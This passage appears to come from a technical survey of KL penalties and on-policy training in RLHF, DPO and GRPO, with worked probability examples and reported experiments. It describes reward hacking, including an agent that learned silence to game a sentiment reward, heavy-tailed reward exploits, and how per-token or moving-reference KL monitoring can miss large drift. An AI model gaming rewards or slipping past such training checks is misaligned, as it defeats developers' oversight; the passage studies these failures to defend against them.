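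*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics problems on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It attributes this to forward KL keeping the model's entropy (the spread of its probabilities) higher than is useful for these problems.

Sampling also limits the penalty's effect on rare responses. If D's probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.001, a batch of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no D. The K1 estimate from such a batch is about −0.0009, because C has lost a little probability, although the true divergence is +0.0014. The penalty's formula covers every response, but each training step applies it only to the responses the model sampled. The reward is also applied only to sampled responses, so a response that is never sampled can become more likely only through the shared weights.

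### How far a rare output can rise

A language model's softmax never assigns an output a probability of exactly zero, so the guarantee about impossible outputs does not apply to it directly. The constraint instead depends on how heavily the objective penalizes making a very unlikely output common.

Raising D tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, at C's expense changes two terms of the reverse KL divergence:

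0.001 × log(0.001/0.0001) + 0.499 × log(0.499/0.4999) ≈ 0.0023 − 0.0009 = 0.0014

The KL divergence is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. With β = 1, this change improves the RLHF objective if D's reward exceeds C's by more than about 1.6. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.16 is enough. The penalty is small because the KL divergence weights each response's log-ratio by its new probability, which for D is still only one in a thousand.

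There is a general limit for any kind of behavior, such as writing malicious code, that many different responses may share. Let p be the behavior's total probability under the reference model and q its total probability under the trained model. The chain rule for KL divergence, which *Potential emergence in LLM agents* applies to responses grouped by type, splits the total into the divergence between the groups' probabilities and the average divergence within the groups. The part within the groups cannot be negative, so

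q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Solving for q gives the highest probability that the behavior can reach:

| Total KL divergence | Behavior starts at one in a million | Behavior starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 27% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

Even a divergence of 0.1 nats, which is small for a whole response, allows a one-in-a-million behavior to become 12,000 times as common, reaching a probability of 1.2%. If the behavior started out a thousand times rarer, the highest probability it could reach would fall by half at most. These figures are upper limits, which the model reaches only if the entire divergence comes from changing how common this one behavior is. Training has no tendency to produce that change unless the reward favors the behavior. However, developers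 usually monitor the average divergence over many prompts, and an average of 0.1 nats is compatible with 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. On that one prompt, the behavior could reach a probability of 76%.

The reward model can supply the reason. In the formula for the optimum, a reward error of 1 multiplies a response's weight by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 this is e^10, or about 22,000. The effect on the response's probability also depends on how the other responses score. The four-response example at β = 0.1 gives very different results for D, which starts at 0.0001 and deserves a reward of 0:

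- If A has reward 1 and D wrongly gets 1 as well, D ends at 0.00033, because A's weight has grown by the same factor.
- If A has reward 1 and D wrongly gets 2, D ends at 0.88.
- If no response deserves a reward and D wrongly gets 1, D ends at 0.69. At β = 1 it would end at only 0.00027.

An error is therefore dangerous when it raises the harmful response's score above those of the good ones. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two responses end up equally likely exactly when the one less likely under the reference model has a reward higher by β times the difference between their reference log-probabilities. For D to become as likely as A, its score must exceed A's by β log(0.3/0.0001), or about 8β, which is 8 at β = 1 and 0.8 at β = 0.1.

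They also derive the optimum for a forward KL penalty, in which each response has probability β π_ref/(Λ − r), with Λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the last of the three cases, where only D has a reward, this formula gives D a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.69.

Values of β used today are often much lower than 0.1. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that 0.04 is common when a program checks the answers, and treats 1 as a stress test. At 0.04, a reward error of 1 multiplies a response's weight by about 7 × 10^10 at the objective's optimum. Real training stops long before reaching that optimum, so these factors don't measure how much a trained model actually changes.

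### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

The calculations so far assume reward errors of modest size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens if errors are occasionally enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their answer depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. The chance of an error above t falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, but more slowly than any exponential function of t in a heavy-tailed one.

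Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The construction is short. Take a reference model with an average reward of 0, pick a target c, and raise the chance of a reward above t to c/t. The average reward is then about c or more. The cost is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t)/P(t)]

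where P(t) is the original chance of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, −log P(t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t grows.

For instance, let P(t) be 1/t², which has a heavy tail, and let c be 10. At t = 10,000, raising the chance of an extreme reward from 10^-8 to 10^-3 requires a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.01 nats. At t = 1,000,000, raising it from 10^-12 to 10^-5 requires only 0.00015 nats. If P(t) has a light tail instead, such as e^-t, the required divergence stays near 10 nats for every large t.

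The model in this construction answers like the reference model nearly all the time but occasionally produces something that the reward model greatly overrates. If true quality is light-tailed, average quality barely changes, no matter how high the measured reward gets. However, Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

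Whether a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed or light-tailed has to be tested. Researchers scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. A model that gave the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search therefore didn't find the exploit that the theorem describes, in which a model gains a large reward with little KL divergence.

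A bounded reward also rules out the failure, because it prevents enormous errors. Tests that mark an answer right or wrong give bounded rewards. But a bounded reward protects against D only if β is also reasonably large, because rewards between 0 and 1 still allow an error of 1. Kwa and colleagues add that errors and quality are probably not independent in practice, so their encouraging result may not hold either. They claim only that the penalty does not exclude the bad models, not that training will find them.

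### Reference models that imitate people

A KL penalty is only as good as its reference model, which is usually an imitation of text that people wrote. Cohen and colleagues point out that a model can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, while the imitator, being unsure, gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is very good by the usual measure. A trained model that also takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

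Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data, and pick a simple event that has never happened so far.
2. Write a modified hypothesis that makes identical predictions until the event happens and then pursues the highest possible reward.
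3. The modified program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its initial weight is at least 2^-Δ times that of the original.
4. Because the event has never happened, the data fit both hypotheses equally well, and the modified one keeps its share of the weight.

The imitator thus assigns a probability of at least 2^-Δ to reward-seeking behavior after the event. A model in training can switch to that behavior while increasing its KL divergence from the imitator by at most Δ bits. If Δ were 20, this limit would be about 13.9 nats, roughly the increase from making a one-in-a-million behavior certain. More training data helps very little. It makes the simplest event that has never happened more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

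No real language model is such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. But they tested part of the argument with an agent trained from the open model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a chat, and the original Mixtral played the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

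With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, because once a transcript contains several silences, Mixtral assigns a higher probability to more of them. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, chose the untrained model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

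Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." Mixtral had apparently made this behavior more likely than it is among the people it learned from. Cohen and colleagues also found that with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations, although the divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence of a conversation rather than the average per token.

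One proposed remedy is a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With high probability, an action that the trusted people would never take then has a reference probability of zero. The probabilities no longer sum to 1, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks a person for help. Nobody knew how to build this at the scale of a language model when it was proposed, so it remains theoretical for now.

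### Why a KL penalty does not keep answers diverse

Developers also hope that a KL penalty will preserve the variety of good answers in the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal model does too, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a single answer. The proof is correct, but those probabilities can be extremely small.

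GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses that were equally likely at the start makes the higher-reward one e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the ratio between the two probabilities stays what it was in the reference model, whatever β is. For example, a correct solution that starts one-fifteenth as likely as another correct solution stays that way. So with small β, even perfect training can produce a concentrated model.

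The proposed remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation, raises the reward of every response that scores above a threshold by just enough to make all of them equally likely at the optimum. This is useful if the scores are reliable, but if they aren't, it removes the protection that a low reference probability provides against responses wrongly given high scores. In the four-response example with A and D both scored 1 and β = 0.1, the ordinary optimum gives D a probability of 0.00033, while the modified optimum gives A and D about 0.5 each.

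*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared KL penalties with a method that replays correct solutions the model found earlier in training, using the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. On one task, the model's diversity score was 0.91 before training, 0.931 after training with a KL penalty (β = 0.3), and 0.557 after training with replay. The model trained with the penalty also solved slightly more problems within eight attempts (82.5% against 79.7%). On a mathematical task, the penalty again gave more diversity, but the model solved only 20.7% of the problems within eight attempts, against 81.6% with replay. A KL penalty can preserve variety that the reference model already has, but sometimes the trained model solves far fewer problems as a result.

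### Chi-squared penalties

The KL divergence is lenient towards rare outputs because the logarithm grows so slowly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty that grows much faster, the chi-squared divergence:

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ_y π_ref(y|x) [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1]²

With rewards between 0 and R, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Adding the chi-squared term lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11. When only D has a reward, D's probability rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0009 with the added term, compared with 0.69 under the KL penalty alone.

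The chi-squared divergence also limits rare behaviors more tightly than the KL divergence. A one-in-a-million behavior can reach about 0.045% if the chi-squared divergence is at most 0.1, and about 0.32% if it is at most 5. With the same limits on the KL divergence, it could reach 1.2% and 41%. The two divergences are nearly equal for small changes to common responses (both are about 0.0003 when 0.01 of probability moves from C to A), so the chi-squared divergence is stricter mainly for rare responses.

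Huang and colleagues turned this into a method called χPO, which keeps the form of the DPO loss but replaces log t with t + log t, where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. (SquaredPO changes the same part of the loss differently.) They proved that the data for χPO needs to cover only the model it is compared with. Its shortfall in reward against any other model grows with the square root of x/n, where x is that model's average value of t and n is the number of preference pairs. Existing guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst coverage of any model that training could produce.

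The proof requires, among other things, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the optimum. Like DPO's loss, χPO's loss covers only the labeled responses, so it doesn't fully determine the probabilities of the others. To get 0.0009 for D, developers would have to apply the chi-squared penalty to the model's whole distribution, as they do with KL in RLHF. Because the penalty depends only on probabilities, it would limit a rare excellent answer as much as an equally rare harmful one.

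### Moving references, refiners and anchor samples

Keeping a model close to a fixed reference hinders training when the best answers are very different from those the reference model would produce. One solution is to update the reference during training. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, 2026) presents a method that regularly updates the reference model and scored up to 6 percentage points higher on competition mathematics than DAPO, a prominent open recipe from 2025. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes divergence from the model that generated the latest batch of samples. In its experiments with models trained from scratch, GRPO without this penalty got worse over time when the reward came only at the end.

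If the reference model is replaced with the latest model after each round of training, the penalty no longer measures distance from the original. If each round reaches its optimum, the factors exp(r/β) in the formula for the optimum multiply, so ten rounds at β = 1 produce the same model as one round at β = 0.1. When only D has a reward, its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.69 over those ten rounds, and no round moves the model more than 0.12 nats from the one before. The model still ends 5.7 nats from the original reference model, which anyone monitoring only the current penalty would miss.

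Some evidence of the problem comes from image generation. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), letting the comparison model catch up quickly sped up learning but made the KL divergence highly unstable. Instability and large divergence usually accompanied severe reward hacking, in which the generator scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward.

Ma and colleagues replace the KL penalty with corrections. The reference model reads each response from the model in training and either repeats it or fixes its errors with as few edits as possible. The model in training then learns to produce the corrected version if it scores higher than the uncorrected one. This barely discourages good responses, however much they differ from the reference model's own. In their experiments, the method reached higher rewards than a KL penalty and avoided the collapse that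 occurred with no constraint. On four programming benchmarks, its average relative improvement over DAPO was 31%. Its protection against a harmful response depends on whether the reference model recognizes the harm and whether the reward model scores the correction higher.

A third approach reinforces good answers that the model could already give. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its results on new competition problems peaked, then continued training with that peak model as the reference. Without a penalty, the results declined. A penalty weight β between 0.001 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, while β = 1 kept the model stable but stopped it from improving. Higher values of β reduced the reverse KL divergence sharply but the forward KL divergence much less, because the model kept to outputs that the reference model might give but lost many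 of the reference model's other outputs.

ARMOR therefore drops the penalty and adds one correct response from the reference model to each group of sampled responses. It also trains on a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities, which permits larger steps where the reference probability is high. In the experiments, its results on new problems kept improving while the baseline's declined. The added responses preserve correct answers that the reference model gives fairly often, but they do not directly affect D, which is incorrect and uncommon.

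### KL penalties in recent training recipes

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 disagree about the penalty, and most of the debate concerns reasoning models whose answers a program can check. DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO in 2024, used β = 0.04. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 kept the penalty but reduced β to 0.001, according to *ARMOR*. DAPO removed the penalty. Shah and colleagues summarize the reasons: the model can explore more freely, and training uses less memory because it no longer has to hold and run a second model. They also report that Prime-RL, an open training library, seems to have removed its KL term.

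Other recipes weaken the penalty gradually. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts with a small penalty and lets it decay. In a run without the penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving.

| Recipe | KL penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | keeps it, β = 0.001 | stay near the reference model |
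| DAPO (2025) | drops it | exploration, memory |
| Zhang (2026) | keeps it, updates the reference model | stable training over many steps |
| *ReToolSQL* (2026) | weakens it during training | avoid an early loss of entropy |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | replaces it with corrected responses | remove the ceiling on reward |
| *ARMOR* (2026) | replaces it with anchor samples | prevent both decline and stagnation |

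Experiments by Shah and colleagues help explain the disagreement. When the model trained on fresh samples, higher β lowered its scores, and in a programming test the run with no penalty did best. When it trained on samples several updates old, a common way to save time, runs without a penalty became unstable, and a correctly placed penalty stabilized them. The best choice of penalty therefore depends partly on how a recipe generates its samples. However, these tests measured accuracy, and rare harmful outputs can become more common without any loss of accuracy.

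Without a penalty, the objective is the average reward, which, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, doesn't refer to the original model. This does no harm in the four-response example if A is the only response with reward 1, because the optimum then gives A all the probability. But a program that checks only the final answer may pass a response that reaches the right answer and also includes something harmful. If D is such a response, every split of the probability between A and D has the same average reward, even one that gives D everything. Adding the KL penalty, even with a tiny β, would make the optimum keep their original ratio of 3,000 to 1.

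## Training on samples of the model's own output

A fixed set of preference pairs leaves almost every response without a label, but developers can keep adding labels during training. They sample responses from the current model and have a reward model, a program or an AI judge score them. The main argument for this is that responses appear in the samples in proportion to their probability, so the feedback covers whatever the model has become likely to produce. In the bad DPO solution described earlier, the harmful response D had a probability of 0.2501 and the loss did not change. Eight samples from that model would include D at least once 90% of the time. If the scorer gives D a low score for its harm, the next training step makes D less likely, even though nobody anticipated it.

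### One round of online training

Researchers call training on fresh samples online or on-policy, and training on a fixed dataset offline. A round of GRPO goes as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of responses to one prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of 8 by default and more for hard tasks.
2. A reward model or a checking program gives each response a reward.
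3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. A training step raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the step for tokens whose probability has already changed a lot since sampling.
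5. The updated model writes the next group.

Suppose eight samples in the four-response example contain A twice, B twice and C four times, and a checker gives A a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A has an advantage of 1.73 and B and C each have −0.58. If each response has its own logit, a step of size 0.1 raises A's probability from 0.3 to 0.314 and lowers B's to 0.198 and C's to 0.488. D was not sampled, but its probability rises by 0.4%, to 0.0001004, because it gains a little of what B and C lose. If training continues this way, D's probability on average starts to fall once A's passes about 0.37.

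If all responses in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore advises training on prompts that the model currently solves 20% to 80% of the time.

Other online methods differ mainly in the middle steps. Proximal policy optimization replaces the group average with a prediction from an additional network. In online DPO, the model writes two responses to each prompt, an annotator (usually another AI model) picks the better one, and training minimizes the DPO loss on the new pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version that keeps the original reference model throughout. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes one that replaces the reference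 model after every round, like the moving-reference methods in the previous section.

### Samples set against marked bad responses

Samples can also be useful without a scorer. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, looked at the preferred responses in human preference data and found that many were themselves harmful. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization, discards the preferred responses and keeps only the ones that people marked as worse. Merely lowering the probability of those would soon damage the model, so its own samples take the other side of the comparison. The loss is

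−log σ( (β/K) Σ_i log [π(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x)] − α log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where y_1 to y_K are the samples, y_l is the bad response, and α and β set the weights of the two sides. With one sample and α = β, this is the DPO loss with a sample in the place of the preferred response.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, with 11 samples for each. To get harmless samples early in training, they added moral instructions to the prompts when sampling. Reward models trained on SafeRLHF scored the results, and GPT-4 compared them with Alpaca's own answers:

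| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no further training | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Only lowering the bad responses (gradient ascent) | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO, one human-labeled pair per prompt | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO, all human-labeled pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| DPO, samples paired with bad responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
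| Distributional Dispreference Optimization | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| The same, without online sampling | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.8% |
| The same, without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether on-policy sampling helps. Dropping online sampling made almost no difference, which Duan and colleagues attribute to having generated most samples in advance anyway to save time. Dropping the moral instructions removed nearly all of the benefit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model told to behave well can write better examples than the human-preferred responses in this dataset, but weak evidence for sampling from the model at its current stage of training.

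Without a scorer, the method also lacks the safeguard that makes sampling attractive, so the loss raises D's probability if D is among the 11 samples. Each sample has only one eleventh of the weight, which limits the damage, but as D becomes more common, it also appears more often among the samples treated as good. Developers can filter the samples first. In a test on the small model Phi-3-mini, using GPT-4o to select better samples improved helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78 and barely changed harmfulness (−15.13 before, −15.35 after).

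### Spreading a reward model's judgments over unlabeled text

A reward model can score any text, so the responses don't have to come from the model in training. Fisch and colleagues use this in a method called reward model distillation. It takes two unlabeled responses to the same prompt and minimizes

( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) − β log [π(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_1|x)] + β log [π(y_2|x) / π_ref(y_2|x)] )²

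The loss is zero when β times the difference between the two log-ratios equals the difference between the two rewards. This gives the loss a finite target, whereas DPO always pushes a pair with a single label further apart. The reward model can score all the pairs once, before training, and the language model doesn't need to generate text during training.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1 and the others 0, and β = 1. With the pairs A and B, A and C, and C and D, the only model with zero loss is the RLHF optimum. Fisch and colleagues proved this in general for pairs that cover every possible response, provided the reference model gives each one some probability. With any realistic number of pairs, however, most responses never appear in the loss.

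Their main experiments reused the responses from the preference pairs, so they don't test this use of unlabeled text. They test the effect of biased labels instead. A reward model trained on human judgments of Reddit summaries acted as the true judge, and the researchers selected 30,000 of its comparisons, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. When the longer summary won half the time or less, distillation beat DPO, and distilling from five reward models with different length biases usually worked best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling from a single reward model worked best. On ordinary helpfulness data, the gain was small. The model distilled from five reward models beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO.

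The version with several reward models also adds a forward KL penalty, which mostly guards against losing common responses.

### What the data must cover

Coverage is how well the responses in a dataset represent those that a trained model might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage*, consider preference pairs sampled from the reference model. Global coverage means that, for some fixed number C, no model that training could produce makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does. The DPO model then falls short of the best value of the RLHF objective by at most about C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the rewards implied by the model's log-ratios, measured on responses from the reference model. Without global coverage, there is no guaranteed limit on DPO's shortfall.

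The proof uses three responses, and the reference model gives the third zero probability. Suppose the implied rewards of the first two are both too low by 0.1. With β = 1, each of these two ends at exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its correct probability, and the remaining 9.5% of the total probability goes to the third response. With β = 0.1, the same error moves 63% to the third response. In both cases, the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. This counterexample requires only a small error, whereas the one by Xu and colleagues required a preference that people hold with complete certainty.

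A softmax gives every response some probability, so real language models technically have global coverage. But C can be so large that the guarantee is useless. For example, a response with a reference probability of 6 × 10^-61, like the 200-token answers in the first section, allows C to be as high as 1.6 × 10^60.

RLHF needs a weaker coverage condition because the reward model's scores are bounded. If they lie between −R and R, the RLHF model is at most 2R/β nats from the reference model, and coverage has to hold only for models within that distance. This limit still allows large changes. At R = 1 and β = 0.1 it is 20 nats, and in the previous section 10 nats were enough to raise the probability of a behavior from one in a million to 76%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a model within the limit can make some responses enormously more likely, and they have to assume that C stays reasonably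 small for such models.

Enforcing the KL penalty requires samples from the model in training. Song and colleagues isolated the benefit of such samples with a hybrid method, HyPO, which minimizes the DPO loss on a fixed set of pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples. Nobody scores the samples. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts with two sizes of the open model Pythia, HyPO won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 and stayed closer to the reference model:

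| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.2% | 44.9 | 25.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 48.4% | 69.0 | 45.1 |

HyPO still did worse than full RLHF, so scoring the samples probably helps too. Even 25 nats is far above the limit calculated in the previous section for keeping rare outputs rare.

Coverage also depends on what responses have in common. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, with comparisons covering only 50 of them. Both DPO and RLHF correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. When 500 responses had nothing in common and the data covered half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered responses, even though their quality could be arbitrarily bad.

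Kim, Bai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from single training steps. In their analysis, a DPO step makes a response more likely if people prefer it more often than the model's log-ratios predict, and less likely if they prefer it less often. The step has no direct effect on responses outside the data. When they trained on a single pair, most other responses hardly changed in probability, but one similar in meaning to the preferred response became clearly more likely. They recommend online DPO because new samples can add good responses that the original pairs missed.

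### How much faster online training can be

Kim, Yun and colleagues calculated how much the new samples help. Each round moves the model closer to the target, so its samples cover the target's likely responses better and the next batch of comparisons is more informative. To reduce the error to ε, offline training needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while online DPO needs on the order of C log(1/ε), where C again measures coverage. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000C comparisons for offline training and 4.6C for online DPO.

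The result assumes that log-probabilities depend linearly on known features and that the annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The first batch must also contain about C comparisons, and C can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting model and the target. Sampling speeds up learning once the starting model gives useful responses fairly often, but finding very rare ones still takes many comparisons.

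### When RLHF and DPO differ

Even perfect coverage doesn't make the two methods equal. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assumed unlimited preference data and asked what happens when one of the networks can't represent the right answer:

| What the networks can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| Both the true reward and the best language model | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
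| The true reward, but not the best language model | RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better |
| The best language model, but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good as RLHF and sometimes better |
| Neither, with matching limits | RLHF and DPO are equally good, and online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with different limits | Either can win |

In the second row, online DPO may fail to close the gap even with a carefully designed sampling procedure, so more samples can't fix every weakness of the DPO loss.

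Shi and colleagues think the second row is more realistic than the third for networks of equal size. A reward model only has to score complete responses, while a language model has to choose each token according to how good all the possible continuations are and how probable they are under the reference model. This may explain why OpenAI could train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters.

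RLHF can also need less data than DPO. In a task that Shi and colleagues constructed, the true reward depends on only k of a response's d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of at most about √(k log d / n). For d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 20,000, these bounds are 0.5 and 0.07, again leaving out constants. The advantage shrinks with more data, and beyond about 1.1 million comparisons the bounds are no longer enough to prove a gap.

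### Which alternatives survive GRPO

Online training also affects the variety of correct answers. When a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, the average reward depends only on their total probability. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO still tends to concentrate on a few correct answers, because the model samples common answers more often and therefore reinforces them more often. If one correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.02, training raises the first answer's logit 15 times as much on average. The ratio between their probabilities therefore grows unless the KL penalty is strong.

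*F-GRPO* examines how group size affects this process. Suppose common correct answers have a total probability of 0.3, a rare correct one has 0.01, and the rest are wrong. A group harms the rare answer when it contains both right and wrong answers, and therefore changes the model, but does not include the rare one. The chance of such a group is 41% with 2 samples, 87% with 8, 53% with 64 and 8% with 256. Small groups often leave the model unchanged, and very large ones usually include the rare answer, so typical group sizes are close to the worst for it.

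*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probabilities of the most likely next tokens during training. Under GRPO, the top candidate's probability steadily rose relative to the others. Training only on correct samples sped this up, while training only on incorrect ones slowed it but did not stop it.

They measured the consequences with pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts solves a problem. Pass@1 shows how reliable a single answer is, and pass@K for large K shows whether the model can still find a solution at all. These are average results on six mathematics benchmarks, with K = 256 for the smaller model and 128 for the larger:

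| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 | pass@256 | Qwen2.5-32B, pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 76.4% | 29.4% | 75.9% |
| GRPO | 41.7% | 76.1% | 46.5% | 71.6% |
| Correct samples only | 39.5% | 72.5% | | |
| Incorrect samples only | 39.5% | 80.3% | | |
| CaSP | 43.4% | 80.5% | 49.0% | 76.5% |

GRPO made single answers far more reliable, but the larger model could no longer solve some problems even with many attempts. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. However, on logic puzzles that the starting model rarely solved, GRPO raised pass@128 from 28.7% to 48.6%.

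Peng and colleagues propose CaSP, which changes training at positions where the model is unsure of the next token. In correct responses, it shares part of the reinforcement among the few most likely tokens, and in incorrect ones, it penalizes a token more strongly if it was the top candidate. On a toy problem with six correct three-letter sequences, GRPO ended up with one sequence. GRPO with an entropy bonus, which simply rewards variety, found all six but was right only 48% of the time, while CaSP found all six and was always right.

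CaSP raises the probability of some tokens that no one has scored, merely because they are already likely under the model. Later samples can test them, but a harmful continuation among the top candidates gets the same initial boost as a harmless one. Peng and colleagues also point out that a useful token outside the top few gets no boost.

As training concentrates probability on fewer responses, sampling becomes a weaker safeguard because the model produces fewer different responses to score. In the four-response example, eight samples contain 2.8 different responses on average at the starting probabilities. If training raises the probability of A to 0.99 and leaves B and C with about 0.005 each, the average falls to 1.1.

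### Rare outputs and wrong scores

How soon a bad output turns up depends on its probability and the number of samples:

| Probability of the output | Chance that it appears in 8 samples | In 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |

D could therefore become ten times as likely, from 0.0001 to 0.001, and a group of 64 responses would still not include it 94% of the time. Training runs use many prompts, which makes a behavior easier to catch if it is possible on all of them. One response to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts would yield about three examples of a behavior with a probability of 0.0001. Penalizing those examples could also make the behavior less likely on other prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Sampling is much more likely to miss a harmful response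 that is possible on only a few prompts.

When the model does draw D, the effect depends on the scores of the other responses in the group. If D scores 0 and the other 63 responses score 1, D's advantage is −7.9, which pushes it down very strongly. If half the group scores 0, D's advantage is only −1, the same as for a harmless wrong answer.

A wrong score does more damage online than offline. If the scorer gives D a reward of 1 and the other 63 responses 0, D's advantage is +7.9. Training then makes D more likely, so the model draws it more often, and each new draw raises its probability again. The DPO loss on the pair A and B would never have rewarded D directly. A KL penalty limits this growth only if β is large enough. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that repeated training on the judgments of a single AI annotator can lead to overfitting or degenerate models. Drawing more samples doesn't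 correct a wrong score, because the same scorer judges all of them.

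## Lowering the probability of named bad outputs

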